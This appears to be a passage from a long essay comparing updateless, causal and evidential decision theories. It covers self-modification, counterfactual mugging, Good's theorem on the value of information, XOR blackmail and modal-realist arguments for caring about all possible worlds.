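Such differences may be common in reality. A person's decision about whether to program an AI to take some action probably resembles other people's decisions. If a far more capable AI considers the same action a thousand years later, its decision may resemble those of other advanced AIs. A defender of UDT can answer that every stability theorem needs some such assumption, and that it is enough for UDT to be stable in simple cases and to choose sensible successors in harder ones. That is a reasonable research plan, but it weakens the premise that UDT never recommends its own replacement, because UDT does recommend it when changing itself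 affects the world in ways that its later behaviour would not.

### What updating agents turn into

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon and expects to face Newcomb's problem that afternoon, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If the predictor will examine the agent after noon, the agent wants its successor to take one box, which is worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking two. If the predictor examined it at eleven, the rewrite cannot affect what is in the box, and taking one box would only forfeit $1,000. The successor will therefore take one box only if the predictor examined the agent after noon.

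Similarly, the successor pays in counterfactual mugging if Omega made the prediction after noon and the agent did not yet know at noon how the coin had landed. An EDT agent produces a different successor, which also takes one box when the prediction came before noon, because the agent's decision to rewrite itself is evidence about what the predictor foresaw. But this successor too refuses to pay if the agent already knew at noon that the coin had landed heads.

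These successors can be as stable as UDT. Suppose someone offers at three o'clock to turn the CDT agent's successor into a UDT agent. The successor judges the offer, like everything else, by what CDT would have recommended arranging at noon. A UDT agent would take one box even if the prediction was made at eleven, which wastes $1,000 by the successor's standard, so the successor declines. Reflective stability therefore cannot show that UDT is better than the successor of CDT.

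A defender of UDT can object that noon matters only because the agent happened to gain the ability to rewrite itself then. It seems arbitrary for the number of boxes an agent takes to depend on when it gained that ability. UDT has no such cutoff, but it does need a prior, and the choice of prior can be arbitrary too.

Stability is also easy to achieve. An agent that follows alphabetical decision theory and must choose between "keep" and "replace" will keep its theory because K comes before R, but nobody would count this in the theory's favour. Stability counts for more in an agent that compares itself with alternatives by expected utility, as UDT 1.1 does. However, the successor of CDT also makes that comparison, and each agent uses its own standard. Stability therefore shows that an agent's way of deciding agrees with its standard, but not that the standard is right. Instability is more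 informative, because an updating agent that wants to bind itself has found fault with its future choices by its own present standard.

### A lone CDT agent among cooperators

A CDT agent does not always want to become more like a UDT agent, even when it can foresee the problems ahead. In Dai's 2TDT-1CDT puzzle, nearly everyone in a population follows UDT or its relative TDT (timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT). A few agents follow CDT, and nobody can tell who they are. The agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. If 1% of them follow CDT and the payoffs are as above, the UDT agents still do best to cooperate with strangers, and they earn 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 on average. A CDT agent defects and earns 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 on average, so it would earn less if it converted to UDT.

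One reply is that the CDT agent profits only because UDT agents mistake it for one of themselves. They cooperate because they believe their partner's choice will match their own, so an agent they misidentify can exploit them. The UDT agents might also threaten to defect against everyone, to remove any incentive to send CDT agents into the population. This works only if whatever produces the CDT agents responds to incentives, which random mutation does not.

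Disguise is not essential, however. *Decision Theory Paradox* describes a game for three players who care only about how many children they have. A player who cooperates gives each of the other two players three children, and a player who defects gives itself two. CDT agents always defect, while TDT agents cooperate if at least one other player also follows TDT.

| Group | Children for each TDT agent | Children for each CDT agent |
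|---|---|---|
| Three TDT | 6 | – |
| Two TDT, one CDT | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT, two CDT | 2 | 2 |
| Three CDT | – | 2 |

The two TDT agents in the second row cooperate even though they know that the third player will defect. Each has 3 children if both cooperate and only 2 if both defect, and they cannot help each other without also helping the third player. If groups form at random and a share p of a large population follows TDT, a TDT agent has 2 + 2p + 2p² children on average and a CDT agent has 2 + 6p². TDT agents therefore have more children when p is below one half and fewer when it is above, so neither theory drives out the other.

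This gives the TDT population as a whole no reason to convert to CDT, because each agent would then have 2 children instead of 6. But a single agent that could convert alone would have 8. CDT passes the test of reflective stability in a group where the other two players already follow TDT.

### Agents that had no chance to commit

The argument from stability concerns an agent that can foresee the problem, whereas Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads. An agent might prepare for this by committing itself to the best policy for all such problems, including those it has never heard of. Schwarz reports that Wolfgang Spohn endorses a commitment of this kind for Newcomb's problem, but objects that nobody can tell whether it would help without knowing which problems are likely. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* recommends a general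 commitment, which would at least cover later encounters.

That does not settle the case of an agent that made no commitment. Meacham considers the complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current probabilities, not its initial ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is correct. This is a fair defense of cohesive decision theory, but it gives the agent no reason to adopt the theory. Meacham's case for adopting it relies on its verdicts being intuitive, and critics such as MacAskill find the updateless verdict in *Bomb* highly unintuitive.

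An updating agent that has just seen heads gains nothing, by its own standards, from becoming a UDT agent while Omega waits for payment, because the change would cost it $100. Once Omega has gone, the agent has every reason to commit to paying the next time, provided that the next coin has not yet landed.

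## Why an updating agent may hide evidence from itself

Instead of rewriting itself, an updating agent that expects to refuse Omega after seeing heads can avoid finding out how the coin landed. This seems strange for a rational agent to want, since anyone can ignore free information that turns out to be useless. A well-known theorem formalizes this reasoning, and defenders of UDT object that updating theories sometimes lead an agent to pay to avoid information.

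### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this result in an unpublished note in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet that gains $1 if a certain horse wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. Suppose the horse has an even chance, so betting and not betting are both worth 0. A tipster offers a free forecast. He forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80% of the time when he forecasts a win and 20% of the time when he forecasts a loss. An agent that listens will bet only when he forecasts a win, so listening is worth ½ × ($0.80 − $0.20) = $0.30. If the forecasts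 were useless, listening would be worth 0, which is no worse than not listening.

The proof takes two lines. Let the possible states of the world be K_i, the possible results of the observation e_k and the available acts a_j. Following Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, write

g(k, j) = Σ_i P(K_i) × P(e_k | K_i) × U(a_j, K_i)

for the amount that result e_k contributes to expected utility if the agent does a_j. Then

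Value of choosing now = max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

Value of looking first = Σ_k max_j g(k, j)

The second value is at least as high as the first, because choosing the best act for each result cannot do worse than using one act for all results.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that the agent is sure it will update correctly and then take the best act, that its acts are not evidence about the state, and that looking changes neither the state nor the available acts. Checking that a match is dry by lighting it violates the last assumption, because it uses up the match. Most importantly here, the agent's payoff after one result cannot depend on what it would have done after another, since g(k, j) depends only on the act that follows result e_k.

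### The covered coin

Counterfactual mugging violates that condition. Suppose Omega has tossed the coin and covered it, and asks whether the agent will hand over $100 if the coin is heads. The agent may look before it answers, and Omega collects or pays afterwards. If the coin is tails, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that agreed without looking, or to one that looked but would have agreed if it had seen heads.

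An updating agent that doesn't look at the coin will agree, and so expects $4,950. If it looks, it will refuse after heads. Omega can predict this, so the agent gets nothing after tails either and expects $0. The agent should therefore pay up to $4,950 to keep the coin covered. A UDT agent can look, see heads and pay anyway, so it expects $4,950 whether or not it looks.

Good's proof goes wrong here because its formula chooses the better action for each coin result separately. Agreeing contributes −$50 to the expected value through heads and +$5,000 through tails, while refusing contributes $0 through each. The formula therefore adds $0 for heads to $5,000 for tails, so looking appears to be worth $50 more than not looking. But no agent can get the $5,000 without the −$50, because Omega pays only agents that would also agree after seeing heads.

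Ignorance can have a further cost. Suppose someone also offers $20 for naming the side that landed up. A UDT agent looks and expects $4,970 in total. An updating agent that looks ends up with only the $20, so it does better to stay ignorant and guess, which gives it an expected $4,960.

If Omega made its prediction before the agent arrived, a CDT agent refuses whether or not the coin is covered, so it won't pay to avoid looking, but an EDT agent still will.

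The cover does the same job as the device that pays automatically, and the agent would pay the same amount for it. It adds to the case for UDT because wanting it conflicts with the principle that free information should not make anyone worse off, which many people accept for reasons unrelated to Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares use this principle in favour of FDT, but they say it has force because FDT agents obtain more utility. If blinding oneself were important for getting more utility, they would plausibly endorse it. An updating agent can reply that it gets the $4,950 by blinding itself. Once it has seen heads, it can no longer avoid the evidence, and its earlier wish to do so does not make paying look any better.

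### Peeking into Newcomb's box

EDT agents avoid evidence in some cases where CDT agents do not. In Skyrms's example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem offers a free look inside the opaque box and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An EDT agent will refuse, because whatever it saw, it would take both boxes to gain the extra $1,000, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version in which the agent sees the contents unless it pays $1. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent expects $990,000 if it stays ignorant and $11,000 if it looks, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

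A CDT agent takes both boxes in either case and has no reason to refuse the look. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for CDT as long as the observation changes neither the utilities nor the chance that a given act has a given result in a given state. This condition holds when the prediction has already been made, but it fails in the covered-coin case with a later prediction, because the decision to look affects what Omega will pay.

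A UDT agent can look and still take one box. It expects the same $990,000 as an EDT agent that stays ignorant, but it doesn't have to pay to avoid looking.

### The blackmailer's letter

Soares and Fallenstein designed another problem in which an EDT agent pays for good news. A wealthy trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who never lies learns whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts how the program would respond to a message that asks for $100 million and explains the rule for sending it. The researcher sends the message only if either there is a scandal or the program would pay, but not both. Yudkowsky and Soares replace the scandal with termites and call the problem *XOR blackmail*, after the logical term for "one or the other, but not both".

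Once the message arrives, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the message | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
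| Refuse | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Before any message arrives, an EDT agent can do this calculation too. If it expects to pay, it should be willing to spend up to $99.6 million on a filter that deletes the researcher's messages unread. A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying cannot affect the scandal, and a UDT agent refuses because refusing is the better policy. Neither has any use for the filter, because the message gives an agent that refuses a free and perfectly reliable warning.

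Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-knowledge does not stop an EDT agent from paying here. The agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and expects to pay. It avoids paying only if it is so certain of refusing that it gives paying zero probability and cannot evaluate that option. Their point counters a common defense of EDT, on which an agent that knows its own inclinations can already infer whatever its act would reveal, so the act is no longer evidence of anything.

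### Paying for a worse signal

In the covered coin and Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent avoids evidence to stop itself from making a later choice that it now disapproves of. Isaacs and Levinstein constructed a case where this reason is absent. John's captors secretly toss a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before that, they show him one light in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, each light is red with probability 90% and otherwise green. If it landed heads, these chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red. He forgets each round after it ends, and he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees a red light.

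Paying gives John more red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of tails. Suppose he weights the two outcomes by the number of red lights he expects to see in each:

| John's policy on seeing red | Red lights after heads | Red lights after tails | Probability of torture, given red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Pay | 0.29 | 1.89 | 86.7% |

If John follows EDT and cares much more about torture than about money, he pays. Yet the captors torture him half the time under either policy, and paying costs him $1.09 on average. Under CDT or FDT he would not pay, because nothing he does can affect the coin.

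The result depends partly on his beliefs about location. If John uses SSA, he learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. This has a probability of 19% after heads and 99% after tails, whether or not he rigs the device, so he puts the chance of torture at about 84% either way and keeps his money. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this reply by making one light bright and the other dim, in an order set by a second coin. No two lights then look alike, so there are no identical observations for John to divide probability between under SSA, and the figures return to 90% and 86.7%. Brightness plays the same role here as wall colour in Conitzer's white, black and grey rooms.

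Isaacs and Levinstein consider their case a stronger objection to EDT than Newcomb's problem. The only predictor in their case is John's ordinary knowledge of himself. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they are poorer, so EDT's defenders can't reply as they do to Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box end up richer. A requirement that John's choice be self-ratifying would plausibly stop him from paying, but Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of such requirements because these sometimes rule out every option.

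An agent makes John's mistake only if it updates on the light and also treats its choice as evidence about the coin. A CDT agent updates but keeps its dollar, because it does not treat its choice as evidence about the coin. An EDT agent that judged the two policies by the prior would also keep its dollar, because before the first light it would see a 50% chance of torture under both.

| Case | EDT | CDT | UDT |
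|---|---|---|---|
| Covered coin, Omega predicts after the answer | Pays not to look | Pays not to look | Can look, agrees anyway |
| Covered coin, Omega predicted earlier | Pays not to look | Indifferent to looking, refuses | Can look, agrees anyway |
| Newcomb's problem with a free look | Pays not to look | Can look, takes both boxes | Can look, takes one box |
| XOR blackmail | Would pay for a filter | Reads the message, refuses | Reads the message, refuses |
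| John and the lights | Pays to weaken the signal | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

### Evidence about other agents

EDT agents sometimes seek evidence about what their choices reveal. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers agents that influence each other only by reasoning alike, not by predicting one another. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. If Alice's sending raises the chance that Bob sends by 50 percentage points, sending is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to her. If it raises that chance by only 10 points, sending is worth 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70. When the two possibilities are equally likely and Alice and Bob can't find out which is true, they do best to send nothing. If they can find out, they send only when the link is strong and expect 25 cents each, so each would pay up to 25 cents to know.

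When influence runs in one direction, the evidence an agent wants can be surprising. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's. Alice wants Bob to help her, which he will do if he helps whoever can influence him. If he reasons as she does, she should follow the same policy and help Carol. Finnveden concludes that Alice has reason to check whether Carol can influence her, but not whether she can influence Bob. She should ignore her own decision when she checks, because it is already fixed and taking it into account would make Carol appear to have no influence on it.

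Finnveden also describes how learning can leave an EDT agent worse off. New evidence may weaken the link between its reasoning and that of others, so it stops cooperating in arrangements it used to favour. Or it may learn too much about its own bargaining position. Suppose that Alice and Bob are equally likely to come to power, and that whoever does can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3. If they reason alike, a plan to give is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to each of them on average. But if Alice learns, before committing to the plan, that she will hold power, she has nothing left to gain from Bob and keeps her unit. Before learning this, she would therefore sacrifice up to 1 unit to stay ignorant until she has committed.

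This is counterfactual mugging without Omega, so it is harder to dismiss as a product of imaginary predictors, although it still requires two people whose decisions are closely linked. A UDT agent would honour the plan even after learning that it held power.

### Looking and letting an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow doubt, for reasons unrelated to prediction, that it is always rational to look before choosing, even when looking is free. In one of their examples, a clock has a single hand and 60 unmarked positions. A person who glances at it can narrow the hand down to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle, but cannot tell which three they are. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. A bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays $1 then looks good but loses. If the hand is at an even position, the same bet on "odd" looks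 good and also loses. Someone who knows this in advance should neither look nor bet.

Their second example concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a number drawn from 1 to 100 determines the payoffs in both choices, and people can learn for free, before choosing, whether it is 11 or lower. If it is, the two choices become the same, so in at least one of them these people will be willing to take the option they originally rejected. If it is higher, the two options in each choice pay the same amount. These people therefore have reason not to look before at least one of the choices. Their preferences violate expected utility theory, but Ahmed and Salow do not think they are obviously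 irrational.

This partly defends an EDT agent accused of hiding from evidence, because it shows that a reasonable person can reject the principle "always accept free information". Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle, that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. For example, an agent that can bet on heads or tails could let its bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow.

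| Policy | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads |
| 2 | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Tails | Tails |

Policies 1 and 4 ignore the weather and are the same as the two simple bets. The best of the four policies is therefore at least as good as the better of the two bets, however the agent ranks them. The agent does not need to observe the weather if it can program a computer to place the bet.

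This supports updatelessness better than Good's theorem does. A UDT 1.1 agent that looks can choose among all the policies that the observation makes possible, including those that ignore it. An updating agent that looks gets only the policy made up of its later choices. With the covered coin, that policy is to refuse after heads, and the agent can get a better policy only by covering the coin.

### Whether an updateless agent has anything to fear

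*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), a LessWrong post, twice described an updateless agent as scared of learning more. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that he did not recognise updatelessness as "refusing to learn things or being terrified of information". In his view, updatelessness prevents information from doing harm. He treats learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted, so a UDT agent never has to remain ignorant to stay consistent with its earlier plans.

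Soto agreed and said that the description had been a caricature for general readers. He meant that the agent uses its prior to decide whether its later actions should depend on a piece of information, and sometimes decides that they should not. If its actions depend on what it learns, it can respond well in some situations, but other agents may exploit it. No rule independent of its beliefs can determine which information it should respond to.

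Suppose an agent and its rival can divide 100 units, and the agent learns that the rival has committed to taking 80. At that point, giving in yields 20 and refusing yields nothing. But some rivals commit only if they predict that the agent will give in, and otherwise settle for 50 each. Let q be the prior probability that the rival is of this kind. A policy of giving in has an expected value of 20 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 50q, so refusing is better if q is above 0.4. The agent has no reason to avoid learning of the commitment, but whether it should then give in depends on q.

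Another commenter suggested treating the wish for ignorance as a warning. If an agent calculates that some true information would harm it, it has found a situation where it would misuse that information, and it can correct its policy there. At worst, it can do what it would have done without the information. Soto accepted that a correct UDT agent does not avoid information, but replied that it can still be wrong when it decides in advance what to respond to, and that this is a problem with its prior rather than with looking at the information.

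UDT 1.1 never avoids evidence, but UDT 1.0 sometimes does. In the game with two buttons, a UDT 1.0 agent that is stuck on red earns $5, but it would press green twice and earn $10 if its two turns looked the same. It should therefore pay up to $5 not to know which turn it is on. UDT 1.1 has no reason to pay, because it chooses green twice whether or not it can tell the turns apart.

Even a UDT 1.1 agent should avoid information when someone penalises it for knowing. This exception is more common than Yudkowsky thought when he allowed for it. He expected it only if some perverse agent was willing to lose by imposing the penalty, but a court may dismiss any juror who has read about the case, and has good reason to do so. A juror who wants to serve should therefore avoid the newspapers, however fairly she would have voted after reading them. Good's theorem does not apply to her because it assumes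 that getting information carries no penalty. Her problem is still fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the court would dismiss her for something she did.

Harder cases arise when others penalise knowledge because they expect people to misuse it. Suppose Omega cannot predict what the agent would do after seeing heads and can only check whether it looked. Most people who look refuse to pay, so Omega gives the $10,000 only to agents that agreed without looking. Omega cannot detect that a UDT agent would pay after seeing heads, so that willingness earns the agent nothing. The agent should leave the coin covered and should pay up to $4,950 to do so, as should any updating agent that would agree without looking.

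## Modal realism and caring about every possible world

An agent that first hears of Omega's game after seeing heads had no chance to commit itself or to cover the coin. It has a reason to pay only if it still cares about what happens in the tails world. Modal realism provides such a reason. If all possible worlds exist, the coin landed tails in some of them, and whether Omega hands over $10,000 there may depend on what the agent does here.

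### Lewis's worlds and Tegmark's

David Lewis, the philosopher who developed modal realism, held that for every way a world could be, there is a world that is that way. These worlds exist in the same sense as ours, and events in one don't affect any other. On his view, "actual" works like "here". Speakers in every world correctly call their own world actual, so the word gives no world special status. So an agent that sees a coin land heads learns that it lives in a heads world, but the tails worlds still exist.

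The physicist Max Tegmark defends a mathematical version of modal realism. He says that the physical world is a mathematical structure and that every other mathematical structure exists in the same sense. Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, does not object to the weaker idea that the world has the same form as some mathematical structure. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai recommends the collection of all mathematical structures, which Tegmark calls the Level IV multiverse, as the default setting for a general decision theory. One reason is that nobody can rule out its existence. Another is that an agent might have preferences about mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically. An AI with such preferences would try to improve all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason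 about.

### From other worlds to paying

Applied to counterfactual mugging, the appeal to modal realism by the commenter on Taylor's post runs:

1. The world where the coin landed tails is as real as the world where it landed heads.
2. What the agent does after heads settles what Omega predicts in the tails world.
3. It is parochial to care more about one real world than another just because one lives there.
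4. So the agent should pay.

To leave self-interest aside, suppose the agent passes any money on to a hospital. Paying costs the hospital here $100 and brings the hospital in the tails world $10,000. An agent that cares equally about both hospitals will pay even after updating to certainty that it lives in a heads world, because learning where it lives doesn't change what it cares about. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) points out that this reasoning works for agents "born into" the problem, who never had a chance to commit to paying beforehand. An EDT agent with these preferences can follow it without changing its decision theory.

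The third premise is stronger than it needs to be. If the agent cares k times as much about the tails world as about its own, it should pay whenever k × 10,000 is greater than 100, which means whenever k is greater than 0.01, so even an agent that cares fifty times as much about its own world should pay.

The second premise excludes CDT, of which Lewis himself was a leading defender. Since Lewis's worlds are causally isolated, paying in this world cannot cause Omega to do anything in another, so a CDT agent will keep the $100 however much it cares about the other hospital. The argument therefore works only for agents that take into account what their choice is evidence for, or what follows logically from it.

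### Dai's four readings of probability

If the coin lands both ways, it is unclear what it means to give each outcome a probability of one half. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers four accounts of what the weights measure.

| Which worlds are real | What a probability measures | Dai's worries |
|---|---|---|
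| Only one | Belief about which one is real | The choice of world seems arbitrary, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive |
| All | Belief about which one the agent is in | Before any observation nothing favours one world over another, yet the weights cannot all be equal |
| All, to different degrees | How real each world is, or how much "reality fluid" it has | The degrees seem arbitrary, and the agent starts with no information about them |
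| All | How much the agent cares about each world | The weights seem arbitrary, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

Dai's main complaint about all four is arbitrariness. The weights an agent starts with should reflect total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information, and Dai asks where that information came from. Evolution might have built useful expectations into our genes, but if we trust them because evolution resembles a long process of updating, that process also needed starting weights.

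Dai leans towards the fourth reading because it tolerates arbitrariness best. Nobody expects a person to derive a love of music from total ignorance. The fourth reading also fits UDT, which multiplies each world's weight by its utility without determining which world is real. Dai concedes that this reading may only add another hard problem to the existing ones about values.

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, reaches a similar view by looking for bets that would measure a probability. Bets for money do not work in general, because $10 is worth little after hyperinflation. Matolcsi then imagines a bet whose prize has a more stable value, such as a happy planet coming into existence far away. If someone is indifferent between getting the planet if there is hyperinflation and getting it with a 10% chance from a random number generator, they give hyperinflation a probability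 of 10%. This works for everyday questions. But if the question is whether we live in a simulation, the planet's value depends on whether it appears inside the simulation or outside it. If the question is how many alien civilisations there are, an extra planet may be worth less in a universe already full of life. In such cases, Matolcsi prefers to ask which action to take, because any probability given as an answer would also depend on the agent's values.

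### What an observation changes

If weights measure concern, a grey sky is no reason to revise them. It does change which worlds the agent can affect. Suppose an agent gives 30% of its concern to worlds where it rains today and 70% to worlds where it stays dry. Measured by weight, the morning is grey in 98% of the rainy worlds and 18% of the dry ones. When the agent sees a grey sky and decides whether to take an umbrella, its choice makes no difference in worlds where the morning is clear. The worlds where it does make a difference have weights of

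0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294 (rain)

0.70 × 0.18 = 0.126 (no rain)

The ratio is seven to three, so the agent acts as if it had updated to a 70% chance of rain. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent's answer after heads also affects the tails worlds, so their weight stays in the calculation.

Someone might object that expecting rain seems different from caring about rainy worlds. Matolcsi replies that anticipation is itself a kind of bet, because anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, and that time is useful only if the event happens.

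The last post in the same series, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, shows how far observation can pull an agent's behaviour away from its original concerns. Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his concern to worlds weighted by the simplicity of their laws. The rest goes to what he calls mystical distributions, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds. But the world he sees appears to follow simple laws. What he does in it can affect the most dramatic worlds only if some strange story is true, for instance that a deity in a dramatic world raises its heirs in simple-looking ones. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then divides by four because they are unnatural. His influence on what he cares about then comes from two sources:

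Simple worlds: 0.1%

Mystical worlds: 99.9% × 0.1% × ¼ ≈ 0.025%

Simple worlds therefore account for about 80% of his influence. Further adjustments, mainly for how hard it is to know what would help a dramatic world, raise the figure to about 99%. Matolcsi says the numbers are made up, but they show how a person could care mostly about dramatic worlds and still live almost entirely as a materialist.

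### What equal weight can mean

If there are infinitely many worlds, an agent cannot care about them equally by giving each the same weight. Equal positive weights add up to infinity and weights of zero add up to zero, so the agent cannot calculate an average in either case. The argument for paying needs only a weaker kind of equality, in which a world gets no extra weight for being the agent's own.

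One way to choose the numbers is to treat each world as the output of a computer program. Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that no world exists more than any other, proposes caring about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. In the comments on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya 2014), he calls this the closest he can get to measuring all worlds equally and denies that it discriminates against complicated worlds. To see why, suppose a computer reads every infinite string of zeros and ones as a program, ignoring any digits after the program ends. Half of all strings begin with any given digit, a quarter with any given pair, and a fraction 2⁻ⁿ with any given program of n digits. Treating the strings equally therefore gives a ten-digit program eight times the weight of a thirteen-digit one.

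The result depends on which *universal Turing machine* is used, meaning an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many of these machines, each with its own programming language. Matolcsi imagines a friend who puts the chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room at 50%. On some universal machine, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program, because Bigfoot is built into the language. Switching machines changes the weight of any program by at most a fixed factor, and with unlimited evidence the machines' predictions converge. But Matolcsi has to decide whether to enter the room using only the evidence he has.

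For an updateless agent, more evidence may not help. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy unless the heads worlds have more than 100 times the weight of the tails worlds. Suppose that on some machine, the program for each tails world is seven bits longer than the program for the matching heads world. The heads worlds then have 2⁷ = 128 times the weight, and the updateless policy is to refuse. Seeing how the coin lands does not correct this, because the agent keeps both sets of worlds in its calculation. Such a machine looks contrived, but calling it more complicated than another requires a standard of simplicity, and choosing that standard raises the same problem.

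Dai doubts that simplicity is what we value. In a comment on Benya's post, Dai suggests that a brain with finite information cannot distribute its concern across worlds too differently from some simplicity weighting. An agent that uses such a weighting would look fairly reasonable to us even if its values were wrong by our standards. Matolcsi objects that anyone who now adopts a preference for simple worlds is cheating, because that preference became appealing only after physics had succeeded. He would rather start with broader concerns and use observation to direct his efforts. If simpler descriptions earned more concern, a civilisation could earn more by building the largest obelisk in the universe, which would make it easy to pick out. Matolcsi declines to care more about a civilisation for that reason.

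The post *PSA* (2026) describes letting probabilities depend wholly on preferences as unmotivated, and proposes not weighting worlds at all. It draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's work with hyperreal numbers, a number system in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. An agent might then add up everything it cares about across all worlds and see whether an act increases the total. But the post also notes that such sums depend on the order in which the worlds are added, so an arbitrary order could replace the arbitrary weights.

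### Caring only about the actual world

Many people will say that they do not care about other worlds, however real those worlds are. According to the argument, this is parochial if modal realism is true, because they care only about the world they live in. But people also favour their own children over equally real strangers, and few would call this irrational. Parochialism is a moral criticism, and an agent can reject it without contradicting itself.

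Updating is harder to defend on the fourth reading. Before the toss, the agent gave heads worlds and tails worlds equal weight, and after seeing heads it gives all the weight to heads worlds. If the weights measure concern, the observation has changed what the agent cares about. We expect evidence to change an agent's beliefs, but it is odd for seeing the result of a coin toss to change the agent's values. The agent can reply that it always wanted things to go well in its own world and has now learned that it is a heads world. Its values are then unchanged but indexical, and the argument depends on whether indexical values are reasonable.

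### If every possibility happens somewhere

Universal concern may also make every choice pointless. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Adams asked what could be wrong with bringing about an evil that would occur in some other possible world anyway. Suppose someone can save a drowning child. If they do, a counterpart in another world lets a similar child drown, and if they don't, a counterpart saves that child. Mark Heller argued in 2003 that nothing anyone does can then change the overall pattern of good and bad. *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* argues more generally that we cannot affect what is possible, either by causing it or through the correlation between our choices and those of others. If what matters is what is possible, we therefore cannot affect what matters.

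Lewis replied that this is a problem only for a very pure utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total good wherever it occurs. Other people can care about what they themselves do and about those around them. This reply protects ordinary morality but does not support the argument for paying, which relies on the impartiality that Lewis gives up.

Another reply, from the philosophical literature on modal realism, compares the case to Newcomb's problem. Nothing a person does here causes their counterpart to save a child or not, so saving the child here means one more child saved across the two worlds, whatever the counterpart does. CDT recommends taking both boxes for the same reason, and a person who reasons this way will also treat Omega's prediction in the tails world as fixed and keep the $100.

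One reply that is compatible with paying uses Dai's model of worlds as programs. In that model, no counterpart can run the agent's algorithm S on the same input and get the opposite answer. Some programs contain a glitch that reverses S's answer, but describing the glitch makes them longer. If it takes twenty extra binary digits, those worlds have about a millionth of the weight. A history in which the child survives has a short program if S returns "save", but needs the longer program with the glitch if S returns "don't save". So even if every possible history occurs somewhere, the agent's choice affects how much weight the good histories have.

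This reply relies on weighting worlds by simplicity, or in some other way that penalises glitches. Lewis's worlds include rescuers and bystanders whatever the agent does, so without such weights, caring about every world gives the agent no reason to act. A defender of the argument therefore cannot treat the choice of weights as a technical detail to settle later.

*Caring about possible people in far Worlds* also discusses the worry that infinite numbers could paralyze us. If we should worry about merely possible catastrophes nearly as much as about actual ones, and there are infinitely more possible ones, nothing we do about the actual ones seems to count. Matolcsi avoids this by capping the value of each thing he cares about. If he gives 2% of his concern to the share of the universe that is full of joy, then filling the whole universe with joy is worth 2%. Learning that there are a hundred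 times as many stars does not raise the cap, and increasing the share by 0.1 percentage points still adds 2% × 0.1% = 0.002% to his total.

### Wishful weights

If the weights are a matter of preference, a person might put all the weight on worlds that go well. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why anyone should bother with worlds that are hard to improve, when there are infinitely many where everything goes well by default. Dai answered that people don't ignore the hard worlds for the same reason they don't rewrite their utility function to give everything infinite utility. A person who cares about those worlds wants them to go better, and ceasing to care wouldn't improve them.

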